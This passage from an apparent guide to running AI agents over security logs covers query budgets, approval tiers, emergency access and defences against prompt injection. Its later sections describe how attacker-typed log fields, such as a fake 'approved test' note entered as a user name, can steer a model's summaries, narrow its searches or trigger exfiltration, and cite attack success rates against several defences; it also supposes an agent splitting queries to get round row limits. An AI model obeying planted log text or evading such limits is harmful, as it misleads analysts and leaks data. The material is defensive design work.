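Vendors also change their limits. Another Microsoft page lists an eight-minute limit for data lake queries, double the current figure. The broker's settings should include the date each value was last checked.

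### What a time filter saves

Microsoft charges for each gigabyte of uncompressed data that a query scans in the Sentinel data lake, and queries through the MCP server are charged the same way. It bills storage at one-sixth of the uncompressed size, so a table that grows by 200 gigabytes a day adds only about 33 gigabytes a day to the storage bill. Anyone who uses that bill to estimate the cost of a search could therefore underestimate it.

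In 2025, Microsoft published a preview price of $0.005 per gigabyte for its East US region. Prices vary by region and contract, but at that rate the 200-gigabyte table would cost:

| Period | Data scanned | One query | Every hour for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,400 GB (1.4 TB) | $7 | $168 |
| 90 days | 18,000 GB (18 TB) | $90 | $2,160 |
| 1 year | 73,000 GB (73 TB) | $365 | $8,760 |

Seven dollars is far less than an hour of an analyst's time costs, so ordinary searches don't need rationing. The main risk is repetition. An agent that kept ten 90-day queries running at once, each taking almost the full four minutes, would complete about 150 in an hour and spend around $13,500 without exceeding either of Microsoft's limits on the number of queries.

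Before running a query, the broker can estimate its cost by multiplying the table's daily volume by the number of days and the price per unit of data. It can then escalate any query estimated to cost more than, say, $20. A query that reads the same table twice may cost twice as much, which is another reason to count sources in the tree.

Microsoft also lets administrators limit spending by setting a threshold for data lake use, after which the service blocks new queries (shubh_khandhadia, 2026, *Enforce Cost Limits on KQL Queries and Notebooks*). Queries that are already running continue, so the bill can still exceed the limit. According to the announcement, the limit covers queries in the Defender portal, scheduled jobs and notebooks. The announcement doesn't mention the MCP server, so a team should test whether the limit also blocks an agent's queries.

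If everyone shares a single threshold, an agent that uses it up on the 12th of the month also blocks the analysts. Administrators can raise the limit or turn it off during a breach, if one of them is available. Splunk's *MCP Server release notes* describe a dashboard, added in May 2026, that shows how much computing capacity the MCP tools use. It can help an administrator find a runaway agent before anyone has to raise a limit.

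### Many small queries

Limiting each query does not limit how much data an agent can retrieve in total. Suppose the broker returns at most 1,000 rows per query, and the case gives an agent access to senders and recipients in the email table for 1 to 14 October. If the company handles fewer than 1,000 messages an hour, the agent can request one hour at a time and retrieve every row for the two weeks in 336 queries. At 30 queries a minute, that takes about 11 minutes.

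Even without bad intentions, an agent that reaches the row limit may split its search by date to get a complete answer, as a good analyst would. The combined results are the same large extract the limit was supposed to prevent. In the Facebook case, KrebsOnSecurity's figures work out at about 4,500 queries per engineer or developer, so a limit on the size of each query might have made little difference.

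Rate limits only slow this down. Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting* sets no limit by default, and when an administrator adds one, the count restarts every minute. An agent could use its full allowance at 9:00:59 and again at 9:01:00. Each server in a group also keeps its own count, so a limit of 20 calls a minute could allow 60 across three servers.

A better answer is a running budget for each case and each user. The broker might keep totals like these:

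```
                          rows returned        data scanned      queries
case INC-2047             4,200 of 10,000      6 of 20 TB        38 of 200
analyst, last 24 hours    9,700 of 15,000      11 of 30 TB       90 of 300
```

The case budget limits the total when three analysts and two agents work on the same incident. The user budget limits someone who spreads a large extract over ten cases. Both budgets also need to count queries, because a query such as "how many command lines contain this word?" returns only one row however much it discloses.

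The broker should reserve part of the budget before a query runs and release whatever the query doesn't use. If it updates the totals only afterwards, it can allow ten simultaneous queries to use the same remaining 1,000 rows of budget, and together they can return 10,000. When a tool uses a service identity, it must pass on the name of the person who made the request, or everyone using the tool will share its budget.

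*APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of how well models investigate intrusions, uses a different kind of cumulative budget. Each model can write up to 50,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per case while it searches the logs through an audited, read-only interface. This limits how long the model can work but does little to limit how much it reads, since a two-line query can return thousands of rows.

Past cases are the best guide to setting a budget. If nine out of ten investigations needed fewer than 8,000 rows, a limit of 10,000 will seldom be too low, and a person can extend it when an investigation needs more. Budgets won't stop an insider who takes 500 rows a day for a year, but a running total over a longer period, perhaps each quarter, would at least make that visible.

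### When a result is incomplete

Limiting the number of results can mislead a reader who mistakes part of a result for the whole. Suppose a query matches 4,300 scheduled tasks on the finance servers, one created by an intruder and the rest by a software update, and the broker returns only 1,000 of them. All 1,000 belong to the update, so the model reports that the tasks are routine, but the intruder's task is among the 3,300 that the broker didn't return.

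The platforms do not always make it clear when results are incomplete. Microsoft reports a "partial query failure" when a KQL result exceeds the engine's maximum. If a query runs out of memory, Microsoft warns in the error message that the results "might be incorrect or incomplete". But a query that ends in `take 1000` finishes normally with 1,000 rows, because that is the limit set in the query. Splunk can also finalise a search early if it reaches the maximum duration set for the user's role, and the partial results can look like complete ones.

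The broker should therefore attach an explicit flag to every result:

```
complete:        no
reason:          row limit
rows returned:   1,000 (more exist)
order:           newest first
period searched: 1-7 October
```

To set the flag, it can request 1,001 rows and pass on 1,000. If the extra row arrives, the result is incomplete. A separate query can count all the matches, but that requires another scan. Sorting the rows newest first before cutting them also helps, because the analyst then knows where to look for the rest.

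The warning shouldn't depend on the model's summary. Software can print "This result is incomplete" above whatever the model writes, and can stop an agent from closing a case based on an incomplete search. An incomplete result can still prove that something happened, for example if the intruder's task is in the first 1,000 of 4,300 rows, but it can't show that nothing else happened.

Data can be missing even when the row count is correct, because Microsoft cuts off field values longer than 32 kilobytes. A search could therefore miss a word near the end of a very long script. For fields like that, the analyst may need to check the original file on the computer.

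Error messages can be ambiguous too. The Microsoft Sentinel data lake returns the same message, "Table could not be found or is empty", when a table doesn't exist, when it contains no data and when the user lacks permission to read it. A model could easily summarise all three as "no events found". The broker already has information on which tables exist and which the request may use, so it can replace the message with the actual reason.

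## Deciding which queries need human approval

The broker's check escalates requests that need human approval, but someone must first decide which requests those are. Approvers will soon stop reading the queue if the list is too long, but if it is too short, sensitive searches will run with only the approval of software that cannot judge their purpose. De La Cruz and colleagues call for human approval of "sensitive hunts", and each organisation must define which hunts are sensitive in its own logs.

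### Sorting queries into four outcomes

Before a query runs, the broker can check how sensitive its source is, whether it singles out a person, how much it covers, whether anyone has reviewed a query like it, and what it will cost. The invented company might use these rules:

| | Run automatically | Run and review later | Approve first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Open on the allowlist | Opened for this case by an extension | Needs an extension, or joins two tables | Closed table or withheld column |
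| Person | Nobody named | Account the case already names | Anybody else | Anybody, if there is no case number |
| Breadth | Up to 50 computers | Up to 500 computers | More than 500 computers | Beyond the table's date limit |
| Novelty | Approved template | Free-form draft that an analyst has read | Free-form draft with no analyst present | Command not on the broker's list |
| Cost | Up to $10 | $10 to $20 | Over $20 | Beyond the case's budget |
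| Example | New tasks on the two finance servers, last 7 days | Changed tasks on the same servers, which no template covers | Tasks that Maria Keller's account created on any server, last 7 days | The same search with her manager's name added |

The strictest result in any row decides the outcome. The search for Maria Keller's tasks costs about $7 and reads an open table, but it needs approval because the case does not name her. Adding up points instead could let four low scores outweigh one high score.

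Most investigations involve somebody's account, so requiring approval for every name would overwhelm the approvers. An account named in the original alert is already part of the case, so an agent can search it without prior approval. The agent needs approval to add another person, but can then search that person's account and have the searches reviewed afterward. Otherwise, it could keep expanding the investigation to people named in its own results.

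The broker should check whether a query names someone rather than rely on the requester to say so. It can compare the accounts, addresses and computer names in the query's filters with the staff directory.

Review after a query has run is suitable only when the company could tolerate the data being exposed, because a reviewer who objects the next morning cannot undo what the analyst has read. An approver also cannot overrule a refusal. If an investigation needs managers' names, the table's owner has to change the allowlist first. That takes longer, but it leaves the decision to someone who knows the data.

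### What the approver sees

An approver who sees only "J. Okafor requests access to SecurityEvent" has nothing to judge. The request for Maria Keller's tasks might look like this:

```
request:    R-3318, case INC-2047, from J. Okafor
question:   Did Maria Keller's account create tasks on other servers?
reason:     It created one on HQ-SQL-04 at 03:12 on 12 October.
in words:   Lists when, and on which servers, the account "mkeller"
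            created a scheduled task from 8 to 14 October.
assumes:    "mkeller" is her only account.
reads:      SecurityEvent
returns:    TimeGenerated, Account, Computer
expected:   about 15 rows; 1.4 TB scanned; $7
changed:    "last 7 days" became 8-14 October; output columns named
valid for:  one run before 14:00 on 16 October

SecurityEvent
| where TimeGenerated >= datetime(2026-10-08)
    and TimeGenerated < datetime(2026-10-15)
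| where EventID == 4698
| where SubjectUserName =~ "mkeller"
| project TimeGenerated, Account, Computer
```

The approver compares the question with the restatement. If the question is about one account and the restatement describes every account, there is an error. The approver also sees the exact query, because some approvers read KQL and because it is what the broker will run.

The assumption is worth checking because many administrators have a separate account for privileged work. If Keller does, the search could return nothing while an intruder uses the other account.

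The analyst should write the reason for the query in their own words. A model can produce a fluent justification for almost any search, so the approver would learn little from it about why the analyst wants these records.

The broker can find the expected number of rows by running a count first, but that scans the same data and costs another $7. The count also reveals part of the result, since a zero would mean that the query found no tasks under Keller's account. The broker should either show the count only to the approver or estimate the number from similar past searches.

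The approver should be able to accept a request, refuse it, or send it back with a suggestion, such as "try the finance servers first". Any later approver should see earlier refusals. Otherwise a requester can keep asking different approvers until one says yes.

### Binding an approval to one query

Without the line that contains "mkeller", the Keller query would return the tasks created by all accounts. Any edit to an approved query must therefore void the approval.

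When the approver accepts a query, the broker can store a hash of it along with the requester, the case and the expiry time. The broker computes the hash again just before the query runs and blocks the query if the hashes differ. Even a stray space voids the approval, which is inconvenient, but allowing harmless edits would require someone to decide which edits are harmless.

A query's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. A query that uses `ago(7d)` covers different days on Friday than it did on Monday, so the broker replaces relative dates with fixed ones before requesting approval. If the query uses a saved function or a reference list, the hash should also cover the current contents of that function or list. Otherwise, a colleague could add forty servers to the list after the approver had accepted a search of two.

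One run within 24 hours is a reasonable default for each approval. If an analyst needs to repeat a search each morning, the approver can allow a fixed number of runs and list their dates.

Under the separation of roles set out earlier, requesters may not approve their own queries. The broker has to check that the requester and approver are different people, not just different accounts, because an administrator with two accounts could otherwise submit a query from one and approve it from the other.

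### How many requests people can read

Suppose analysts and agents at the company produce 300 draft queries a day, and an approver needs four minutes to read each one properly. Reviewing all of them would take 20 hours a day, or the full-time work of two and a half people. If only 5% need approval, reviewing those 15 would take an hour.

That hour can quickly become three. Every edit voids an approval, so if a model redrafts each of the 15 queries twice, the approvers have 45 to read. They would also have 45 to read on a day with 900 drafts, and a day that busy probably involves a serious incident, when analysts most need quick approval.

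The company should set the rules according to risk and then measure the share of queries that needs approval, rather than adjust the rules until that share is 5%. If the share is 12% (36 requests, taking nearly two and a half hours), the team can find the most common kinds of request and write templates for those that don't target a person.

Reviewing queries after they run also takes time, but less than approving them beforehand. If 60 of the 300 drafts run before review and a reviewer reads one in ten of those, the review adds 24 minutes.

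### Approval without reading

Spending an hour a day on approvals achieves little if the approver stops paying attention. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering too many requests. People who work with automated systems can also start accepting the system's suggestions without checking them enough, which researchers call automation bias.

An approver's acceptance rate is not enough to tell whether they are reviewing queries carefully. Someone who accepts 98 of 100 queries may be approving them without reading, or may have received 98 good ones. The same is true of the permission prompts that coding agents show before they run a command. A fairer test is to include a few requests that a careful reader would refuse and count how many the approver accepts.

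Code review offers some evidence of what happens when AI multiplies the work people must approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

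The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for close reading and handled the extra pull requests by approving them without comment.

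Code quality did not obviously suffer. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did follow-up fixes. Reviewers may have been right to approve routine changes with little scrutiny, and automated review, which had spread to about 84% of pull requests, may have caught some errors. But these measures can miss defects, as the researchers acknowledge, and the study covered one company and had no randomised comparison.

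Mistakes in approving queries would be even harder to notice than mistakes in approving code. Bad code sometimes breaks a product, and then somebody reverses it, but an unjustified search of Maria Keller's records causes no visible failure, and she is unlikely ever to hear of it.

The pattern in open-source software is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests each quarter in public AI projects. People usually reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI.

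A SOC has good reason to cut the number of approval requests before it buys software that has another model review them first. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed code reviewers and found no support for the idea that using AI removes the difficulty of keeping up. The survey does not show that the tools are useless, because interviews suggested that overloaded reviewers were the ones turning to AI.

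### What happened when the FBI required approval

The FBI is a rare documented case of an organisation that began requiring written reasons and prior approval for searches its staff had been running fairly freely. The searches are of foreign-intelligence data and are not AI-generated, but the rules resemble the ones above.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. This also picks up their messages with Americans. FBI staff can search the FBI's share of these communications by an American's name, phone number or email address. The government calls such a search a "U.S. person query". *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Inspector General of the US Department of Justice, describes what went wrong with these searches and what the FBI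 changed.

Until 2021, the FBI's systems included this data in searches by default, so some staff searched it without realising. They could also run thousands of names as one batch with a single justification. Batches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign broke the rules, because nobody had specific grounds to expect the searches to return foreign intelligence.

The table below shows the FBI's counts alongside the main rule changes. The counts up to 2024 come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), as reported by the Inspector General. The latest comes from an FBI letter to Congress, as reported by The Record.

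| Twelve months to November | U.S. person queries | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Users must opt in to search the data; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; users write out their reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and similar subjects |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Written reason before the search, not after it; lawyers approve every batch |
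| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers approve every U.S. person query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

Much of the fall probably has causes other than approval. The steepest drop followed the switch to opt-in, which stopped accidental searches. The 2021 figure was also unusually high, because batches of queries for one investigation into foreign hackers accounted for most of that year's increase.

According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), the FBI also changed how it counts queries, removing duplicates starting with the 2022 figures. That probably explains why some accounts give up to 3.4 million queries for 2021 and the Inspector General gives just under 3 million. ODNI also notes that the 2024 law barred nearly all searches made only to find evidence of a crime, which the FBI had been allowed to run.

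Some searches are missing from the totals. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for court approval of these searches, describes a filter tool that let agents pick out a foreign target's contacts and read their messages. The FBI did not treat this as a query, so agents probably used it without approval, and nobody knows how often. A query broker could have the same gap. If an analyst retrieves a whole department's sign-ins and then filters the saved results for Keller, the filtering needs the same check as a new query.

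The share of searches with a proper basis is a more useful measure than the number of searches. Among the queries that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share without a proper basis fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022. By 2023 it was below 1%, according to the Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate*. Approval for every U.S. person query was not required until April 2024, so it cannot explain that improvement. The Inspector General did not try to separate the effects of the reforms, because the FBI had introduced so many in a few years.

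The evidence for approval is strongest for batches of queries. Reviewers found tens of thousands of improper queries in batches from 2019 to 2021, and two after lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023. Some of that drop came from staff running far fewer batches. Still, one bad decision about a batch can affect thousands of people, so checking batches is a sensible use of an approver's time.

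In the year after the 2024 law, reviewers checked 9,089 U.S. person queries and still found 127 that broke the rules. Of the 68 without a proper basis, 37 contained typing errors. In another 12, the user had approval for a search with a limit, such as a type of case, but ran it without the limit. Having the system run the approved text itself would have prevented most of these errors.

Another 49 queries lacked a lawyer's approval, nearly half of them in the first two months of the new rule. The FBI's system has users type in the approver's name and the date, but a broker can look up the approval instead.

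Staff also mislabelled searches. In a separate check of 10,667 queries labelled as not concerning Americans, 64 did concern them, and most of those had skipped approval as a result. The broker, not the requester, should therefore decide whether a query names a person.

The FBI had to revise its rule on written reasons twice. At first, users could pick a reason from a menu, but the surveillance court doubted that this was a real explanation. Then users had to write a reason before opening the results, but some found ways to read the results without writing one. Since 2023, they have had to write the reason before running the search.

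Requests about politicians or journalists sometimes waited weeks or months for approval, though staff said ordinary requests were approved promptly. Several officials feared that paperwork, repeated audits and the risk of discipline were deterring colleagues from running searches they ought to run. None of the interviewed staff who ran queries said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has analysed why the number of queries fell.

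The FBI cannot say how often approvers refused requests because it keeps no record of those that fail. One witness recalled that a former deputy director had turned down "two or three" sensitive ones. A company that wants to know whether approval has any effect should record refusals and narrowed requests from the first day.

### Approving queries or approving policies

Security teams disagree about whether people should approve each query or approve rules in advance and let software apply them.

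In an interview with IT-Online, Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the consultancy Dariel, argues for rules instead of a human click at every step, which he says brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove. He would have people apply their judgment to policies, thresholds and the few decisions with serious consequences.

Approving query templates is more practical than approving each query, because there can be too many queries to review. The FBI's 9,089 queries come to about 25 a day across the whole bureau, while the hypothetical company has 300 drafts. *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, from Help Net Security, reports the vendor's claim that its AI handles more than 8,500 critical investigations a day for its customers. If each needed one four-minute approval, reviewers would spend 567 hours a day on them. A reviewer can also spend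 an hour on a template and test it on real logs, but won't do that for the 200th query of the week.

The best argument for approving queries individually is that rules cover only what the people writing them foresaw, and the same query could serve an investigation or someone's curiosity about a former partner. A colleague who has to approve the request may know which it is. Even if the colleague doesn't notice the misuse, having to ask will deter some people. The FBI's batch queries also show the risk of general approvals, because staff applied one broad justification to thousands of names without considering each one.

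A person should review a query when the potential harm depends on its purpose. When the harm depends on something software can check, such as the table, column or date range, a policy will be more consistent than a tired approver. Policies can therefore govern most queries, leaving individual approval mainly for searches that target particular people or cover a great many people at once.

The tiering rules are a policy, so the SOC should not write them alone. The data protection officer and the table owners should agree to them. Like allowlist entries, the rules should expire unless someone renews them.

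Who approves a query also matters. Just Security argues that if a court decided, an FBI agent who requested an unjustified search would face only a refusal, and so would have less reason to hold back from asking. A company can get part of this effect by using approvers from outside the requester's team and never treating an honest request as misconduct.

### Emergency access

Suppose ransomware is spreading through the finance servers at two in the morning, and none of the approvers answers the phone. The company could lose its payroll data if the analyst waits until eight, so the analyst needs a way to run queries without approval, which security teams call "breaking the glass".

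The FBI's rules let staff skip prior approval when a search could help prevent death or serious injury, but staff must still give a written reason. They seem to have rarely used this exception for batches. The Inspector General counted 243 approved batches and three emergency ones from March 2022 to May 2025. In the year after the 2024 law, reviewers faulted three individual searches run under the exception because the written reasons were insufficient.

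The invented company could follow the same principle:

- **Starting it.** An analyst on duty names the case and types a sentence explaining the emergency. An agent cannot do this, since text that an attacker planted in a log might persuade it that there was one.
- **Scope.** Access covers that case and a list of tables the company chose beforehand. Process events and email metadata might be on it, but HR-linked identity data would stay closed.
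- **Limits.** The broker still checks commands, columns and dates. It raises the row and cost budgets but does not remove them.
- **Time.** Access ends after two hours. The analyst can renew it once, with a new reason, and after that needs an approver.
- **Announcement.** The broker immediately messages the whole security team and a manager outside it, so that misuse has witnesses.
- **Review.** On the next working day, somebody who took no part in the response reads every query and decides whether the emergency justified it.

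The broker may be down during an attack, so the company needs a sealed account that lets a senior analyst search the logs directly. Every sign-in to that account should set off an alarm, and nobody should connect a model to the account.

The review should also consider how often people use emergency access. Two or three times a year is plausible for a company of this size. If analysts use it every week, they may be abusing it, but more likely ordinary approval takes too long. In that case, the company should add approvers or move some routine searches to a lower tier.

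## Handling results that contain text written by attackers

Even when a query runs exactly as approved, its results can contain text written by an intruder. A person reading the rows would probably find the text odd and carry on, but a language model receives it alongside the analyst's question and may follow it as an instruction.

### Who writes the text in a log

When someone without an account at the invented company tries to sign in to its remote-access page, the sign-in fails, but the log keeps whatever they typed as a user name, which could be a whole sentence. Outsiders also choose the subject lines of their emails, the web addresses they request and the identifier their browser sends with each request. An intruder already inside can choose file names, commands and the names of scheduled tasks. Logs generally store all this as written, because changing it would damage the evidence.

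Prompt injection through a web page works only if the model later visits the page. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that logs remove this obstacle, since a single request can contain both an attack and a message for the model that will examine it. De La Cruz and colleagues want systems to treat log fields containing such text as evidence, not instructions. That is the right aim, but models do not reliably distinguish evidence from instructions.

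### From a log entry to the model's next draft

In a hypothetical attack, an intruder guesses passwords on the remote-access page. For one user name, the intruder enters a fake note from the security team saying that the activity is an approved test. An analyst later asks which addresses had many failed sign-ins. The model drafts a correct query, the broker allows it, and the results include the fake note in the account column. The model reads these rows to write a summary or draft a follow-up query, so its output depends partly on words the intruder chose.

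This can do harm in three ways, and the permissions and query limits already in place stop only some of it:

| Consequence | What existing controls stop | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading summary | Planted text in withheld columns | Planted text in permitted columns |
| A query outside the purpose of the case | Closed tables, unapproved searches for new people, queries over budget | Irrelevant or badly filtered queries on the case's own tables |
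| Data sent elsewhere | Query commands such as `sendemail` and `externaldata` | Separate tools for email, chat or web lookups |

The company withheld command lines, full web addresses and subject lines to protect privacy. Outsiders can also write more text in those fields than in any others. Account names remain available because most investigations need them.

Permissions and budgets are designed to catch queries that read too much. A sentence that an attacker planted in the logs could instead lead the model to exclude the attacker's address from its next search. That query would read less than the one before it, so it would pass every limit.

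### Why warnings and filters are not enough

The simplest defence is to tell the model that log fields are untrusted. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, on synthetic logs. They added a message to each malicious entry and asked the model to classify the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. With no defence, the messages succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. Marking each field and warning the model reduced the success rate to 17.3%, and adding a keyword filter reduced it to 13.2%. Combining the warning with a fixed set of answers the model could give, without the filter, reduced it to 11.8%.

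These averages make the defences look better than they are. Two of the four kinds of message, plain orders to ignore instructions and text disguised as encoded data, rarely or never worked even without a defence. An attacker would choose the other two, which falsely claimed authority or imitated the log's formatting. In the published results, those two succeeded on average about 50% of the time with no defence and about 23% with either of the stronger defences.

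Summarising was the most vulnerable task. Messages that imitated the log's formatting succeeded 96% of the time without a defence and 38% of the time with fixed answers. The undefended summaries left the attack out or played it down but never called it benign outright, so a monitor that looks for the word "benign" would have missed them.

Newer models resist standard attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), planted instructions succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of 949 attempts and against GPT-5.5 in none. The researchers warn that this result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, and cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model. Someone guessing passwords can likewise change the planted text with every failed sign-in.

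*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as an architectural problem because a better system prompt cannot remove all the risk while instructions and untrusted text share a context. Filters can also interfere with legitimate work. In a test of GPT-4o reported in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an injection detector cut the share of tasks completed under attack from about 61% to 32%. A detector might do worse in a SOC, where genuine evidence is full of malicious text. Warnings and filters are still worth having as a first layer, but the most important controls should work even if the planted text misleads the model.

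### Fixing the plan before any rows arrive

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. One way to apply it is to have the model write its whole plan first. For the password-guessing case, the plan might be:

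```
1. Count failed sign-ins by source address, 8-14 October.
2. Take the five addresses with the most failures.
3. List successful sign-ins from those addresses, same dates.
```

The broker runs these steps and refuses any others, so a planted sentence can't add a search of the email table or remove step 3. But the addresses in step 3 come from the results, and an intruder could generate enough failures from five other addresses to push the important one off the list.

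In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) apply this defence by having the model list every action that changes or sends something before it reads any data. Ordinary software then checks that each recipient, account or destination appears in the user's request, and asks the user to confirm any that appears only in the data. They tested CapLite with 15 open models, most of them small, on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted instructions. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 16.7% against undefended agents. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 50.2% to 29.0%.

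CapLite still lets planted text influence which records the agent reads and what its final answer contains. In a SOC, reading records is often itself sensitive, so this influence matters more than it may for an assistant that books hotels. The broker would need to fix the queries in advance as well.

In the same tests, attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models when they used Progent, a defence in which the agent's model writes the access policy. The case scope should therefore come from a person or from rules the organisation has reviewed, not from the model.

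A fixed plan is awkward for investigations because one result often determines the next question. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of their protected agents' failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Some tasks turned out to need another step only after a result came back. The agents also sometimes received data for a date range close to the one requested and continued without noticing. An analyst can instead work in short rounds, running one plan, reading the rows, and then asking for the next plan in their own words. This is slower than letting an agent run alone, but a person interprets the results before the model drafts another query.

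### Returning counts and typed fields

The model often doesn't need the text at all. A count, a time or a network address has a fixed format with no room for a sentence. In the password-guessing case, the broker could give the model this:

```
source address    failed    successful    accounts tried
203.0.113.40      412       1             37 known, 4 unknown
198.51.100.7      9         9             1 known
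```

It compares each user name with the staff directory and counts those that don't match as unknown. The planted sentence becomes one of the four unknown names, and the analyst can open the record to read it. The model loses some evidence, because a list of attempted names can show what an intruder already knew about the company. The intruder can still influence the numbers by making more attempts.

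The broker should restrict the fields before the model reads them. Restricting only the model's answer is weaker, because the planted text has already influenced the model. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, false claims of authority succeeded 15% of the time when the model had a warning and 33% when it had the warning and also had to choose from fixed answers.

For a database agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting ordinary code process the rows. The model writes the query and any code for a chart in advance, and no model sees the data. The analyst therefore has to judge whether the results answer the question, because the model can't.

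### Separating the reader from the planner

Some evidence has to stay as text, such as an email that must be read to decide whether it is phishing. One model can read the email without access to any tools, while a second model plans the queries and never reads the email. Software gives the first model's output a label, such as `result_1`, which the second model can use in a later step without reading the output itself.

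CaMeL, a system from 2025, works roughly this way. Its planning model writes a short program, and the software that runs the program tracks where each value came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues used it in systems where one agent delegates work to others, and found a gap. In one test, they asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A planted instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

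Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The table shows the effect on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks:

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no separation | 86.6% | 76.3% | 78.4% |
| Tasks completed, separation inside each agent | 73.2% | 42.3% | 38.1% |
| Tasks completed, separation between agents too | 66.0% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
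| Attacks that succeeded, in the same order | 0%, 0%, 0% | 24.6%, 0.4%, 0% | 36.1%, 0.5%, 0% |

Separation lowered GPT-5.5's score by up to 20.6 percentage points and stopped no attacks, because none in this test worked on the model even without it. Any protection gained would be against attacks that the test did not include. The loss also varies with the task and the model. On 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, separation inside each agent lowered GPT-5.5's score from 87.5% to 82.1% and Claude Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%. Neither test involved security logs, so a SOC would have to measure the loss on its own cases.

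The reader's answer can still be wrong when the reader and planner are separated. If the reader classifies a phishing email as harmless, the planner will follow its program's branch for harmless emails.

Elastic's alert system shows where such a boundary matters. Its workflow gathers context from logs and other records into one note that every later agent reads. It also closes an alert automatically when the first agent returns a false-positive verdict with high confidence. If planted text in the note misled that agent, the alert could close before any person saw it. The fixed queries that Elastic runs first are not vulnerable to prompt injection. A team that copies the design could also require a person or a fixed query to confirm any closure based on outside text.

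### Closing the ways out

Once a session has read log rows, the simplest protection against leaks is to remove every tool that can send data out of the session. The agent can still draft an email about the incident, but a person has to send it from outside the session. In *LivePI* (2026), a two-layer defence that restricted shell, network and secret-access tools added little friction on a suite of 123 agent tasks. This is some evidence that such restrictions need not be disruptive, but many of the tools in those tasks fell outside the defence's custom rules.

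Web lookups belong on the list of outbound tools even when a vendor labels them read-only, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. When Xu and colleagues planted instructions to fetch an attacker's address, undefended agents fetched it in 85 of 168 attempts. CapLite, which checks the destination, blocked all 168. If analysts need to look up suspicious addresses, the broker can send only a correctly formatted network address, and only to one approved service.

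The summary can also leak data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe chatbots whose answers contained images that made a web request when displayed. The SOC's software should therefore display summaries as plain text, without images or live links to outside sites. Planted text can also remain in a saved case note, so an agent that opens the case later should treat the note as untrusted.

If a follow-up query needs more than the original scope, the broker should require fresh approval under the rules in the previous section. The request should show which record and field prompted the new search, though this helps only if the approver reads the request. For example, if the only reason to search Maria Keller's mail is a sentence in the user name field of a failed login, the approver can see that an outsider asked for it.

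### Linking each claim to a record

None of these defences guarantees an accurate summary, so analysts need a rule for reading one: each claim must point to a record that they can open. De La Cruz and colleagues similarly want explanations to keep observed evidence apart from the AI's interpretation. For the password-guessing case, the summary might look like this:

```
claim                                       evidence               source of the text
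412 sign-ins failed from 203.0.113.40       query Q-71, count      company systems
That address then signed in as "mkeller"    record 5530, account   company directory
The activity was an approved test           record 5118, account   outsider
```

All three links work, and record 5118 contains the words about a test, but they are in the user name of a failed sign-in. They prove only that somebody typed them. A link should therefore name the field as well as the record, and the software should mark the fields that outsiders can write. To confirm an approved test, the analyst would check the company's own testing schedule.

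Pandey and Bhujang would apply this most strictly to conclusions that activity is benign. They recommend that the model cite the fields that support any such conclusion, and that it recommend taking no action only if software can check the evidence.

Models can invent record numbers, so the broker should check that each number the model cites was in the results. Each citation should link to the original entry in the SIEM, not the model's copy of it. A claim that something did not happen has no record to open, so it should link to the query, with the period searched and the flag that shows whether the result was complete.

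An analyst cannot tell from the links what a summary leaves out, so the broker can also list the rows that no claim cites, grouped by address or computer. If the summary covers nine failed sign-ins from one address and ignores 412 from another, the analyst will see the larger group directly below the summary.

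## Turning a drafted query into a standing detection rule

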